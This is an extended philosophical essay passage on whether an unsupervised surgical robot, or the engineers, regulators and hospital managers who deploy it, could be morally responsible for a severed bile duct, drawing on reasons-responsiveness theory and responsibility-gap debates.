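Todd and Tognazzini argue that someone can satisfy all of Fischer and Ravizza's conditions and still be unable to recognise the one reason that matters. They imagine Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony can recognise everyone else's pain as a reason not to hit them, but inexplicably can't recognise yours. He is receptive to reasons in almost every other situation, so he seems to meet the conditions. Yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not have recognised.

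One reply is that Tony's pattern is too strange to count as understandable, but then he would fail the test in every case. He would not be responsible for slapping Jessica either, although he sees that her pain matters. Another idea is that anyone who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise all reasons of that type. This has some appeal, because it would be very odd to see that a promise to Jim matters but not that a promise to Jill does. But Tony could be blind to a whole type of reason. Todd and Tognazzini, who consider this idea, prefer to add a requirement that there be a possible situation in which the same mechanism operates, the same reason is present, and the agent recognises it.

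Tony's blindness to a whole type of reason would be bizarre in a person, but we should expect it in a robot. A machine could recognise scarring, bleeding and abnormal ducts, yet miss every reason that comes from what the patient wants. Its success with the clinical reasons would not show that it could respond to the patient's wishes, and an average score across both would hide the problem. Whether such blindness would excuse the robot, as it seems to excuse Tony, is a question about blame.

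The extra condition also separates two explanations of the severed bile duct. Perhaps the same software would have identified the duct correctly if the camera had been a little further to the left. In that case the robot could recognise the reason not to cut but made a mistake, and it needs to look more carefully before it cuts. Or its training may have left out anatomy of this kind, as Hansen and colleagues left out about a tenth of their organs, and no camera angle would have helped. Then someone has to retrain the robot or keep such patients away from it.

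### Registering a reason and acting on it

Fischer and Ravizza's other claim, that a mechanism able to react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any, is also hard to accept for robots. Suppose engineers gave SRT-H an extra network that detected unclear anatomy with 99% accuracy. The robot would register the reason not to cut but would still cut, because it has no instruction for stopping. It would nevertheless count as weakly reactive, since it corrects a missed grasp. Engineers would have to connect each detection to a suitable action separately.

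People may be less different from robots here than Fischer and Ravizza suppose. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) argues from the case of psychopathy that receptivity and reactivity each divide into at least two sub-systems. If so, a person might also be able to react to some kinds of reason but not others. Whether or not this is true of people, the sensible way to test a surgical robot is to check both its receptivity and its reactivity for each reason separately.

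It also matters how strong a reason has to be before the robot acts on it. Coates and Swenson measure reactivity by how far the actual situation would have to change before the agent did what she had reason to do. One robot might stop cutting after the patient loses 30 millilitres of blood, and another only after 500. Both react to bleeding, so both satisfy the weak condition, but any patient would prefer the first.

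### What a robot might notice and a surgeon might miss

A robot could be receptive to some reasons that a surgeon would miss. Some surgical cameras already detect near-infrared light, which the eye can't see, and can show a bile duct through a thin layer of fat when the patient is injected with a dye that glows in that light. A screen turns the glow into a visible colour, so surgeons benefit too, but a robot could continuously combine it with the force on each instrument, the patient's blood pressure and thousands of earlier images. At least one of the programs that Petrella and Rizzo review already identifies lung cancers from microscope images better than specialists do. A robot linked to the hospital's records could also receive information about the sicker patient before anyone thought to telephone the operating theatre.

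A robot that responds to more signals has more chances to follow the wrong one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a classifier that was supposed to distinguish enemy tanks from friendly ones but allegedly learned to classify the weather, because most of the enemy tanks in its training pictures stood under cloudy skies and most of the friendly ones under clear skies. The story may be apocryphal, but the danger is real. SRT-H's instructions identify the two tubes as left and right, which is adequate as long as the cystic duct is on the expected side. Whether a tube is safe to cut depends on where it leads, and its position on the screen is only a clue to that. To find out whether the robot relies on a tube's position or on where it leads, researchers would have to test it on organs in which the position is misleading.

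### How surgeons fail the same test

The evidence on bile duct injuries suggests that surgeons mostly fail at receptivity. Surgeons misled by the visual illusion reacted properly to what they believed they saw, and presumably would have stopped at once if they had recognised the duct. The critical view of safety compensates for this weakness by requiring the surgeon to look for a reason not to cut, instead of trusting that she would notice one.

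A surgeon may also see the reason and fail to act on it. Coates and Swenson describe two friends who each promise to collect you from the airport and don't come. Marcia is depressed and can't get off the couch, although she knows she should. Thomas wants to watch a film. Both would have left home for a million dollars, so both are weakly reactive, but Marcia's depression makes her less reactive, and she deserves less blame. An exhausted surgeon who knows she ought to take a second look before clipping but fails to do so is somewhat like Marcia. One who skips it to get home for dinner is more like Thomas. A robot doesn't get tired or have a reason to hurry home. If its software requires the second look, it will take it equally reliably at any hour.

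Patuzzo, Balistreri and colleagues (2023), in *Is a robot surgeon with AI the ideal surgeon?*, point out that a robot would also lack the human failing of irritation. They respond to the fear that such a machine would be unable to empathise with patients. They argue that a patient who wants her doctor to have feelings for her is often confusing this with a legitimate wish for care and kindness. Engineers could program a machine to behave kindly, and it would be unlikely to become angry, as human surgeons sometimes do. Patuzzo and colleagues add that emotions should only reinforce a doctor's reasoning, never contradict it, and that a surgeon has to set hers aside in the operating room anyway.

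This is fairly convincing about the operation itself, but much less so about the conversation beforehand. A surgeon may feel uneasy when a patient agrees too quickly, and that unease may rightly count against her plan to operate. It may be how she notices that the patient is afraid, before she can say what made her think so. A robot could be polite throughout and still operate on a patient who would have declined. Perhaps a machine could detect fear from a voice or a face without feeling anything, but its designers would have to build in that ability as well as good manners.

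Prejudice resembles Tony's blindness, as when a doctor takes reports of pain less seriously from one group of patients. Using software does not necessarily remove the prejudice. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) describes a hypothetical manager who rejects a job applicant on the advice of an accredited program, with no way of knowing that the program is biased against Black women. A diagnostic program could acquire a similar bias if it learned from records in which doctors had ordered fewer scans for some patients than for others in equal pain. A human supervisor may not notice the bias, because people tend to trust machines too much. Porter cites the 2013 Asiana Airlines crash, in which three people died and the crew's reliance on automated flight features played an important part.

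Robots have a clear advantage here because researchers can carry out the test on them. They can copy a patient's record, change one line, run the same software again and compare the results, thousands of times if necessary. Nobody can do this properly with a surgeon, because she will remember the first version and may be in a different state for the second. But researchers can only change facts they have thought of, and somebody has to decide which changes should matter. For example, a patient's sex shouldn't affect how much weight a program gives to her pain, but it may properly affect the diagnosis, since gallstones are more common in women.

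### Is registering a fact the same as recognising a reason?

So far, "recognising" a reason has meant little more than the right feature changing the decision in the right way. Some philosophers would say that this leaves out the most important part, since a smoke alarm responds to smoke without recognising it as a reason to leave the building.

Gudmunsen's *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023) opens with a sceptical passage from John Searle. Searle says that a computer program manipulates symbols according to their form, and that any meaning they seem to have is in the minds of the people who program and use it. On this view, a robot that withholds blood after reading a refusal in a patient's file has not recognised anything. It has only sorted symbols in a way that suits the patient and the programmer, who understand what a refusal is.

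Gudmunsen disagrees, arguing that responding to moral reasons does not require consciousness. People competently judge who is a moral agent without knowing whether others are conscious, so, the argument goes, consciousness can't be one of their criteria. One could object that people do seem to know that other humans are conscious, and that a concept can have conditions that are very hard to check. Gudmunsen answers by restricting the argument to non-humans, since we really don't know whether they are conscious. On Gudmunsen's view, a moral agent does need states such as beliefs and aims, but these are functional states, which a thing has because of how it works. Many people already talk about companies this way. A company can intend to close a factory without having a mind in any further sense.

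Yet Gudmunsen also thinks that existing machines fall short of moral agency, because machines that respond to moral reasons normally do so by deferring to somebody else's moral judgement. The robot withholds blood because its designers decided that refusals count, whereas a surgeon may withhold it because she understands that the body and the faith are the patient's. *Reasons-Responsive Machine Compatibilism* (2022), a University of Manchester dissertation, argues that present and near-future autonomous systems do respond to reasons but count as manipulated. Porter is more sceptical and says that today's systems are not moral agents at all, though future ones might be.

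Part of this dispute can be tested. Someone who defers to a list does well when the list covers the case, but has no guidance when it doesn't. Someone who knows why a refusal matters can deal with a patient who refused blood last year, has since left her church, and is now unconscious. They may not be sure what to do, but they will see that the old refusal no longer settles the matter and that somebody should ask the family. If a robot handled many such cases sensibly, including ones its designers had never imagined, there would be much less reason to say that it was only sorting symbols. Whether the robot also had some inner grasp of the reason would not affect the patient's safety, although it might affect whether anyone could blame the robot.

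Kozlovski writes that a system which properly follows human reasons has to identify the relevant ones, weigh them against each other and act on the result. Weighing them may not produce a single best answer. For some patients with an inflamed gallbladder, the medical reasons may not settle whether to operate at once or wait, and the patient's preference should then decide. A robot that always recommended one plan would hide this choice from her.

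The test is also harder to apply when two options are about equally good or hard to compare, because a small change in the facts needn't alter even an excellent surgeon's decision. A robot that doesn't change its decision has therefore failed only if the new fact was a sufficient reason to do something else. It is easy to agree that bleeding from an artery is such a reason, but two good surgeons might disagree about whether a moderate fear of surgery is.

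### Would a language model widen the robot's receptivity?

A surgeon would typically learn five of the seven facts in the table through speech or writing. A large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more text, can take in a referral letter, a patient's hesitant answers or a daughter's remark that her mother didn't know what year it was. It doesn't need a separate input for each kind of reason. Adding such a model might therefore let the robot respond to most of the reasons it would otherwise miss.

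It would certainly remove one obstacle, since the robot would have a way to take in the information. But using language is not enough. SRT-H also takes instructions in ordinary words, but they only select among a few fixed tasks and corrections, as numbers could, so it can't respond to the patient's wishes. Even a model that can read any text might respond to the wording of a record rather than to what the record describes, much as the tank classifier allegedly responded to the clouds.

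Pairs of cases can show which reasons the model responds to. As Nozick's theory suggests, they should test both whether its decision changes when one relevant fact changes and whether it stays the same when only something irrelevant changes, such as spelling or a relative's politeness. For the refusal of blood, a good pair would keep the patient's religion in the record and change only whether she accepts transfusion. If the model plans around a refusal in both cases, it has responded to her religion and not to her decision.

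Neither half is informative alone, because a model can score perfectly on one half without responding to reasons. Suppose there are 100 pairs of each kind. A model that always recommends surgery will score 0 out of 100 when the facts change and 100 when they don't. A model that calls off the operation whenever a record departs from the standard wording could score 100 when the facts change and 0 when only the wording does. Each would average 50% overall.

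Some models also give different answers when asked the same question again, so researchers need to measure how often this happens before they can interpret changes that follow an edit to the record. If a model changes its recommendation in 8 of 100 reruns of an identical record, then 10 changes in 100 after a spelling correction are little evidence that the correction mattered, though a patient would still have reason to worry about a model that inconsistent.

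Asking the model to explain its decisions is a poor substitute for checking how they vary with the facts. Fischer and Ravizza imagine interviewing the agent afterwards, when she could give an account that makes her pattern of choices understandable. This is useful with people, because those whose choices follow a senseless pattern will usually struggle to explain it. But a language model can produce a fluent explanation of almost any pattern, including one in which $5 million is too much for a ticket and $6 million is not.

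A language model might correctly conclude that the patient never agreed to the operation. This would be a gain in receptivity, but it would help her only if the conclusion could stop the robot's arms in time. For the model to protect patients, engineers would have to give it the power to call off an operation and show that it used this power when, and only when, it should.

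## Could the robot itself be blamed?

A patient may be angry with a surgeon who cut the wrong duct, and may be right to be. She might be just as angry with an unsupervised robot that made the same mistake, but her anger would not show that the robot deserved it, because people also get angry with ordinary machines such as printers.

People who argue that the robot could not deserve blame usually start from the premise that only a moral agent can. A moral agent responds to a wide range of reasons, including moral ones, has something at stake in what happens, and owns the process by which it makes decisions. A surgical robot would respond to few reasons, lose nothing when it injured a patient, and make decisions by whatever process its makers installed. If so, blaming it makes no more sense than blaming a scalpel. Any one of these failings would be enough to rule out blame, so someone who thinks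 a robot could deserve it has to answer all three or show that blame requires less than moral agency of this kind.

### Too few reasons

A robot built from existing components responds to very little beyond anatomy. It recognises almost no moral reasons, so it fails Fischer and Ravizza's test of receptivity.

But a better robot might pass, and recognizing only a narrow range of reasons need not rule out all blame. Philosophers distinguish exemptions from excuses. A toddler is exempt because she is not yet the kind of agent who can deserve blame for anything. An excuse covers only a particular action. Tony, who can't see your pain as a reason not to slap you, seems to have an excuse for the slap, but he could still deserve blame for breaking a promise. Similarly, a robot that couldn't see patients' wishes as reasons might have an excuse for operating on someone who would have declined, but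 not for cutting a duct it was fully able to identify.

The philosopher Zac Cogley defends this sort of limited responsibility in The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*. He imagines future military robots that are responsible for what they do in battle because they can tell combatants from civilians, even if they can't tell students from professors. The proposal fits the case of the severed bile duct quite well. It fits surgery as a whole less well, because a robot would need to know a good deal about ordinary life to respond to patients' religion, fears and relatives.

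### Owning the mechanism

If a scientist secretly implanted a new decision process in a surgeon's brain, it might respond to reasons very well, yet its choices would not seem to be hers. That is why Fischer and Ravizza also require her to have taken responsibility for the mechanism. Taking responsibility has three parts:

- She sees herself as the source of her behaviour, so that her choices have effects in the world.
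- She accepts that she is a fair target of other people's resentment, gratitude and blame for how she makes those choices.
- She bases this view of herself on the evidence in an appropriate way.

On their account, people normally learn to take responsibility through upbringing. Parents scold a child for throwing a cup but not for dropping one, and she gradually comes to see that her choices matter and that others may fairly react to them. Once she has taken responsibility for her ordinary deliberation, she is also responsible for later actions that come from it.

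Developers could easily train a language model to say that it takes full responsibility for an operation, but the statement would be evidence only of that training. Fischer and Ravizza saw a similar problem in people. They required a person's view of herself to be based on evidence, partly to exclude someone whose view had been implanted electronically.

It would be more convincing if the system's view of itself matched what it had done. Researchers could test this by giving it the records of 100 injured ducts, half cut by the robot and half already damaged when it started. It should accept blame for only some of its own cuts, and not for those made when, for example, a faulty camera had hidden the anatomy. If it apologised for all 100, it would only have learned to be polite. Accepting blame should also change what the system does next, for example by making it look again before it clips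 a similar duct. If it had developed this view of itself through years of correction, its history would be a little like the child's.

Hakli and Mäkelä argue in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) that no such history would make a robot responsible, because a product of engineering can't have the kind of autonomy that moral responsibility requires. But people don't choose their genes or parents either, so Hakli and Mäkelä need to explain why an upbringing is different. *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (Gogoshin, 2021) cites the philosopher Susan Wolf's argument that someone incapable of cruelty still deserves praise for acting well, even though her character determines what she does. Porter adds that a goal can be yours even if somebody else set it, as when an employer tells a worker to make 100 widgets a day.

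Engineers still have more control over a robot than parents have over a child, because they can aim at a very specific behaviour and rewrite it overnight. This is a strong reason not to blame a robot with a rule for every situation, but a weaker one for a robot that picked up most of its habits in ways nobody planned. It is also harder to blame a robot that the manufacturer has updated since the injury, because it no longer runs on the mechanism that cut the patient's duct. A surgeon changes too, but she usually remembers the operation and can say what she would now do differently.

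### Does a moral agent have to feel anything?

The claim that the robot has nothing at stake could mean that it feels nothing, or that nobody can punish it. Semler (2025) addresses the first meaning in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. She defines a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action, and argues that none of the four capacities this requires depends on phenomenal consciousness. A being is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that being.

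- **Action.** Acting for a reason takes beliefs, desires and intentions, and these often have no feeling attached. Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, and you can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without any sense of longing.
- **Moral concepts.** An agent without consciousness could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing it is bad, and how it changes what people do. It would lack only the knowledge of what pain feels like from the inside, and people don't use that part of the concept when they think about someone else's pain.
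- **Responsiveness to moral reasons.** The agent has to be both receptive and reactive to them. Feelings help people with this, but they can also mislead them.
- **Moral understanding.** Semler borrows a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. They include following someone's explanation of why an act is wrong, giving the explanation in your own words, and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case.

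Understanding is the hardest of these to separate from consciousness. The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that an agent needs at least some sense of what pleasure and pain are like. Semler replies that people understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer even though they can't imagine what its suffering is like, but she recognises that everyone who understands this has felt some pain. She also concedes that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, and that her argument may only shift the burden of proof to those who think consciousness is necessary. Philosophers who consider emotion central to responsibility will probably not accept even that the burden has shifted.

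If her list is right, a robot made from present parts falls short for reasons unrelated to consciousness. SRT-H's networks select a task and carry it out, which might count as action on a generous view, but it is hard to find anything in them that amounts to a belief about a patient. They have no moral concepts, so they can't represent operating without consent as worse than operating under the wrong lighting. A robot that withholds blood because someone ticked a box responds to moral reasons only in a very thin sense, and it has no moral understanding.

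A language model might supply the concepts and pass many of Hills's tests in writing. But a system that could write a good essay on consent would still lack the responsiveness Semler requires if it operated on a patient who had refused.

### Punishing something that cannot suffer

Even a robot with all four capacities might be impossible to punish. Robert Sparrow raised this objection to autonomous weapons in 2007, using the example of an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers had warned that it might attack the wrong targets, and the commanding officer didn't choose this one. That leaves only the machine to blame, but Sparrow holds that punishment must make the offender suffer, in a way that would seem a serious wrong if the offender turned out to be innocent. Frustrating a machine's goals or destroying it would not make it suffer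 in this way. If engineers did build a machine that could, there would be little point in sending it to war in place of a soldier.

That last step is weaker for surgery, since a hospital would want a robot for its skill or availability, not to keep a surgeon out of danger. The rest of the objection applies, and Cogley thinks it might cover medicine as well as war.

Cogley accepts that punishment in the strict sense must harm the offender. But people defend punishment because it deters, restores trust, expresses condemnation or teaches the offender a lesson, and he thinks that disabling or destroying a robot to condemn what it did could have the same effects, provided that engineers had given it "machine guilt". This is an internal state that represents what the robot did as wrong, and how seriously wrong, and causes it to rate such actions differently in future. Machine guilt would not have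 to hurt to work, as human guilt does. Cogley thinks that simply wanting a wrongdoer to suffer is no better a reason for punishing humans than for punishing robots.

This is a good answer to the claim that only something that suffers can deserve blame, but it is a weaker reason to punish a robot. Cogley asks why engineers shouldn't build robots that revise their behaviour as soon as someone tells them they have done wrong, and he allows that they might. A hospital would surely prefer such a robot. Punishing one robot to deter others would also be pointless, because the manufacturer could install the correction in every copy.

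Restoring trust and expressing condemnation depend more on the people who are watching, and some evidence suggests that they would blame a robot. In an experiment that Cogley describes, a robot called Robovie judged a game and wrongly told participants that they had not found enough items to win. Afterwards, 65% held Robovie at least partly accountable, whereas none would have held a vending machine accountable. Most participants thought Robovie was acting by itself, but the experimenters were secretly controlling it from another room, so people will blame a machine even for something that other people made it do.

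### Lower standards of responsibility

Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, tries to apply to machines some of the ways people hold each other responsible. As Gogoshin summarises his view, there are three kinds of responsibility, and an agent may have one without the others. An action is attributable to someone if it reflects her character. She is answerable for it if it reflects her judgement about what there was reason to do. She is accountable for it if it reflects how much regard she has for others.

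The surgical robot might be responsible in the first sense, to a modest degree. If it regularly cut when the picture was unclear, people could fairly call it reckless, because they would be describing a stable feature of the robot rather than a single accident. To be answerable, it would have to give an explanation that matched how it had decided, which even a fluent language model may not do. Accountability seems impossible for a robot that has no regard for the patient. Tigard points out that people fine corporations without expecting remorse, but he admits that such methods fall short of the responsibility people ascribe to one another.

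Gogoshin goes further, arguing that the human practice of blaming people requires less of them than philosophers think. Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to see the end of the match. His friend's resentment gives him a reason to turn up next time, but that reason is to avoid more resentment, not to keep his promise. If he does turn up, his friend can't see which reason moved him and probably won't ask. Blame therefore requires only that people be sensitive to disapproval, and it produces acceptable behaviour. Gogoshin concludes that anyone who can reliably follow moral norms is a responsible agent. That would include a robot designed to follow them reliably, even though being blamed would never make it feel bad.

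Gogoshin says that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity that makes someone responsible. Oddly, by that standard, a robot that operated against a patient's wishes every week would not be responsible for doing so, while a robot that almost never did so would be responsible when it did.

People also care about motives, not only behaviour. After a bile duct injury, investigators will want to know whether the surgeon fell for an illusion or was rushing to get home, and people will blame her more if she was rushing. Gogoshin replies that evidence about motives is unreliable. It often is, but investigators sometimes do find out. The lower standard seems better suited to deciding whom we can live and work with than to deciding who deserves blame. Gogoshin partly agrees, reserving responsibility in the deepest sense for agents who act directly on moral reasons, and doesn't expect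 robots to be among them.

### A machine that put someone else first

Porter sets a higher standard. She tests theories of moral agency on a mosquito that gives malaria to a sleeping child. The mosquito has goals, may be sentient and does terrible harm, but it isn't acting immorally, so any theory that makes it a moral agent is too broad. For this reason, she rejects an influential theory by Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, under which anything is a moral agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state, adapts, and can cause moral good or evil.

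Porter proposes that a machine would act morally if it learned to put another's needs ahead of its own goal. She imagines a self-driving car on its way to the supermarket that detects a person lying on the pavement with three small children beside her. The car pulls over and calls an ambulance, although stopping lowers its score on the measure it was built to maximise. If it had learned to do this from the people around it, and not from its developers' training, Porter would say it had acted for a moral reason, at least minimally. If someone objects that the car is only pursuing a higher score in the long run, she replies that altruism often benefits altruistic people too.

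To be morally responsible, a robot would need control over what it does and awareness of it, as well as the ability to act for a moral reason. A small child can act for a moral reason, such as when she comforts someone in distress, before she has much control or awareness. A machine with all three could bear what Porter calls "minimal, marginal" moral responsibility, which it would share with the people who delegated the task to it. Porter claims only that such a machine is physically possible.

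A surgical robot would have trouble meeting Porter's standard. Its assigned goal is already to help the patient, so it would rarely have to give anything up for her. It would do so only if its goal conflicted with her interests, as might happen if its developers scored it on completed operations and it abandoned one because scarring made it dangerous to continue. It would also have to learn to do this while in use, without anyone having planned it. Most hospitals would treat unplanned behaviour during an operation as a fault, and if the software changed after approval, the regulator would not have tested the new version. The robots that hospitals were most willing to use would therefore be the least likely to meet the standard.

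### Blaming the robot for the severed duct

Suppose, though, that the robot in the gallbladder case did meet it. Porter says that a human delegate shares responsibility if she knowingly carries out a wrongful task or deliberately goes beyond her instructions. The robot did neither when it mistook the common bile duct for the cystic duct. Like a surgeon misled by the same illusion, it would deserve blame only if it had been careless, for instance by skipping a check it knew it should make. The case for blame would be much stronger if it had understood that the patient refused the operation and had gone ahead anyway.

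Blaming the robot would not make later patients safer. Withdrawing it from use protects them immediately, and successful retraining corrects every copy. Destroying the machine that made the cut would achieve less than either, because the same software would still be running in other hospitals.

People can also use blame to tell the patient that she was wronged, and it can lead to an apology. Someone from the hospital can tell her this without blaming the robot. The robot could produce an apology, but Gogoshin doubts that people would be satisfied by what they saw as a performance of guilt. Gogoshin also warns of a "blame vacuum" in which people blame something that can neither feel guilty nor be forgiven.

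In principle, blaming the robot need not excuse anyone else, because assigning some responsibility to a machine does not reduce the responsibility people bear. Cogley would also punish any programmers or commanders who had acted wrongly. In practice, the robot would make a very convenient scapegoat. It has no reputation to defend, and it would be unlikely to point out that its maker had left unusual anatomy out of its training. The manufacturer would lose little by announcing that the robot was at fault and had been scrapped, and a public willing to blame Robovie might well accept this.

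Tigard suggests that the attending practitioner should often take the blame when something goes wrong in medicine, even if the harm was unavoidable. In the gallbladder case there is no attending practitioner. If investigators blamed the robot instead, they might never ask who trained it, who approved it and who decided that nobody needed to watch it.

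## Which people could be morally responsible if nobody supervised?

Several people helped bring about the gallbladder operation. An engineer led the team that trained the robot, and an official at the regulator approved it. A hospital manager bought it and arranged for it to operate with no clinician watching. A family doctor referred the patient to that hospital for her pain. None of them was in the room when the robot cut the common bile duct, and some philosophers would conclude that none of them deserves blame for the injury.

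### The argument for a responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm that seems to call for blame even though nobody meets the conditions for deserving it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004, when writing about learning machines. He described a growing class of cases in which "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions to assume the responsibility for them" (quoted in Porter). Three years later, Sparrow made a similar argument about the aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. Neither the programmers' code nor the commander's order determined what the aircraft would do, so he thinks it would be unfair to blame the programmers or the commander.

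Applied to the severed duct, the argument is:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it and knew enough about what would happen.
2. The robot's cut caused this injury.
3. The engineer, the official, the manager and the family doctor had no control over that cut, and none of them knew that the robot would make it.
4. So none of them deserves blame for the injury.

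If the robot can't deserve blame either, nobody does.

Premise 3 is quite plausible. The engineer chose the training recordings, but she never wrote an instruction to cut that tube, and the robot's behaviour may have surprised her as much as anyone. The manager could have cancelled the operation the day before, but she could not have stopped the scissors. The family doctor knew only that her patient had pain under the ribs.

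The argument is weak if someone was plainly careless. Suppose a manufacturer left abnormal anatomy out of its training data, as Hansen and colleagues did, and then sold its robot for use on everybody. The people who made that decision would be to blame when the robot injured a patient with abnormal ducts, even though they no longer controlled it. Porter concentrates on harms that nobody foresaw or negligently caused, because a responsibility gap is hardest to deny in those cases.

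### Many hands

Even when people have been careless, there may be so many of them that nobody can work out who contributed what. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this "problem of many hands" in 1980 when writing about public officials. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter that rejects the argument for a gap, gives the example of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized outside Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was already unstable.

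The problem of many hands is different from a responsibility gap. Several people were responsible for the ferry disaster, but it was difficult to find out how much each of them was responsible for. In a true responsibility gap, even a perfect investigation would find nobody responsible. The detailed records that Gumbs and colleagues recommend would therefore help a lot with the problem of many hands, but they could not fill a responsibility gap.

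Porter also thinks that investigators can assign blame without measuring how much each person contributed to the injury. A person's power to change things matters too. A director who refused to pay for more testing may deserve more blame than the junior programmer whose code misread the image, although the code led much more directly to the injury.

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel makes the problem harder by pointing out that a group may know something that none of its members knows. Suppose one team at the manufacturer knows that the camera's colours shift as it warms up, and another knows that the software relies on colour to tell the ducts apart. Nobody knows both facts, so nobody realises that the robot becomes dangerous during long operations. Porter replies that a company doesn't really know anything beyond what its members know, and that each member can still bear a share of responsibility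 for their own part.

That reply seems incomplete, because each team may have done its own part well. But a careful manufacturer gives somebody the job of putting such facts together. If that person neglected the job, she is to blame, and if nobody was given it, whoever organised the work is at fault.

### Control over the risk

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues against premise 1. Suppose a driver with epilepsy knows she might have a seizure at the wheel. She drives anyway, has a seizure, and seriously injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car when it hit him, and she did not know beforehand that she would have a seizure on that journey. Yet she is responsible, because she knew the risk and chose to take it.

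The hospital manager resembles this driver. She knew or should have known that the robot might cut the wrong duct, the best-known danger of the operation, though she did not know that it would injure this patient. If the robot caused major bile duct injuries in 0.1% of planned operations, the rate that Abdallah and colleagues give for keyhole surgery in general, a company whose robots performed 5,000 of these operations should expect about five such injuries. The chance of having none would be less than 1%.

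The example shows that responsibility doesn't require control at the moment of the harm, but not that everyone who takes a risk deserves blame when things go wrong. If the driver had been free of seizures for ten years and her doctors had told her she could drive, most people would feel sorry for her. The chapter allows for this, because it uses "responsible" to mean only that someone is a proper candidate for blame or punishment, and a candidate may deserve neither.

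The chapter also concedes that a gap may remain if nobody could have foreseen the harm. How often that happens depends on how precisely someone has to foresee it. Everybody can foresee that a surgical robot might injure a bile duct, but perhaps nobody could have foreseen that this robot would mistake one duct for another when light reflected off a metal clip from an earlier operation. Almost all surgical injuries are foreseeable if the general description is enough, but almost no new kind of failure is if the precise one is necessary.

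The chapter holds that foreseeing the kind of accident is enough. This seems right for the decision to use the robot at all, because the manager needs to know only how bad the injuries might be and roughly how often they will happen. It seems too strict for the engineer, who can't train a robot to cope with reflections from a clip if nobody suspects they matter. She would still have a duty to look for such problems.

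Relying on someone else's information can also reduce a person's share of responsibility. In another of the chapter's examples, a soldier orders a drone to fire at a suspect it has identified, but a manufacturing defect has made it identify the wrong person. The soldier is still responsible, though less so than if he had found the victim himself and shot him with a pistol. Similarly, a manager who relied on the manufacturer's test results would be less responsible if the manufacturer had concealed the failures, and the manufacturer would be more responsible.

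### Responsibility through delegation

Porter accepts that nobody may have controlled or foreseen the cut, but she denies that this excuses the people who gave the robot the job. She compares them to a drunk driver who hits a child. The driver may barely be able to control the car but is responsible because she chose earlier to drink and then to drive. Philosophers call this tracing responsibility back to an earlier decision. In the robot's case, Porter traces it back to the people who decided to use the robot.

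She describes their decision as delegation, building on work by the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci. If you use a food processor, you are still cooking, but if someone cooks for you, you have delegated the cooking and many of the decisions that go with it. A washing machine is more like the food processor, since its designers have specified what it will do at every stage. A robot that has learned to recognise ducts does a task that would require judgement from a person, and its designers have only partly determined how it does so. People who delegate give up direct control on purpose, so they can't use the loss of control as an excuse.

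Starting something does not by itself make you responsible for everything that follows. If you organise a cricket match and the ball knocks out a fielder, his injury is not necessarily your responsibility. Porter says that delegation has two further features. The delegate takes a person's place, and someone has authorised it to do so. In the gallbladder case, three groups of people take part in the decision to delegate:

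- The hospital manager puts the robot to work on patients.
- The regulator's officials decide that it is fit for this work and how much risk is acceptable.
- The engineers set its goals, choose its training data and test it, and so limit what it will do.

According to Porter, the injury is attributable to all of them as if they had acted personally. By this she means that the patient can fairly ask each of them to justify their part in the decision, and that whether they deserve blame depends on how good that justification is.

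A computer scientist whose discovery the engineers used would not be responsible, because she took no part in the decision to delegate the surgery to the robot. The patient's family doctor also took no part in it if she only sent the patient to the hospital and the hospital assigned the robot. But if she requested the robot knowing that no clinician would be watching, she shares in the decision.

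A manager who employs a surgeon also delegates the operation, but the surgeon bears much of the responsibility for her own actions. If a robot can't bear any responsibility, all of it remains with people. Replacing the surgeon with a robot would therefore make the manager responsible for more, and the manager could not avoid this by pointing out that the robot made the cut.

Porter sets three conditions for escaping blame:

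- The person was not negligent.
- The assessment of the risk took account of moral values as well as the severity and likelihood of harm. It should have asked, for instance, whether the people exposed to the risk would share in the benefit and whether they could refuse.
- The robot served a purpose good enough to justify the risk.

The condition about purpose makes Porter's view demanding. In one of her examples, Jacinta takes a self-driving car to the supermarket because it is convenient and she enjoys the technology. The car hits a child. Jacinta was not clearly negligent, and there is nothing wrong with going to the supermarket. But Porter doubts that convenience justifies exposing pedestrians to this sort of risk, and if it doesn't, Jacinta is to blame.

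Suppose two hospitals use the same robot with equal care, and it cuts the wrong duct at both. One hospital is on a remote island with no surgeon, and the other is in a city with plenty of surgeons, where the manager used the robot to save on salaries. On Porter's view, the island's manager may be blameless while the city's manager probably is not, even though neither was negligent and the injuries are identical.

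This distinction is sensible if the robot is riskier than a surgeon, because the city's patients were exposed to extra danger to save the hospital money. It is less convincing if the robot is at least as safe and the hospital spends the savings on other patients. Whether a purpose is good enough therefore depends partly on how the robot's results compare with those of surgeons.

Luck also matters, because a third hospital might use the robot for the same poor reason and never injure anyone. Porter follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman in holding that the manager whose patient was hurt is no more blameworthy than the manager whose patients were unharmed, but is to blame for more things. This fits the idea that the wrong lay in the decision to impose the risk. It won't satisfy everyone, though, since patients and newspapers rarely get angry with a hospital where nobody has been hurt.

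### When everyone was careful

Suppose everyone in the gallbladder case met Porter's conditions. The engineers trained the robot on a wide range of anatomy and looked hard for ways it might fail. The regulator checked their work. The hospital had no surgeon within reach and used the robot only on the kinds of patients for whom it had proved safe. The patient understood the risk and agreed to it. The robot cut the wrong duct anyway, for a reason nobody had imagined.

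On Porter's account, nobody would then be to blame. The people who delegated would still have to answer for what happened, but anger at them would be inappropriate, and pity or sympathy would be more fitting.

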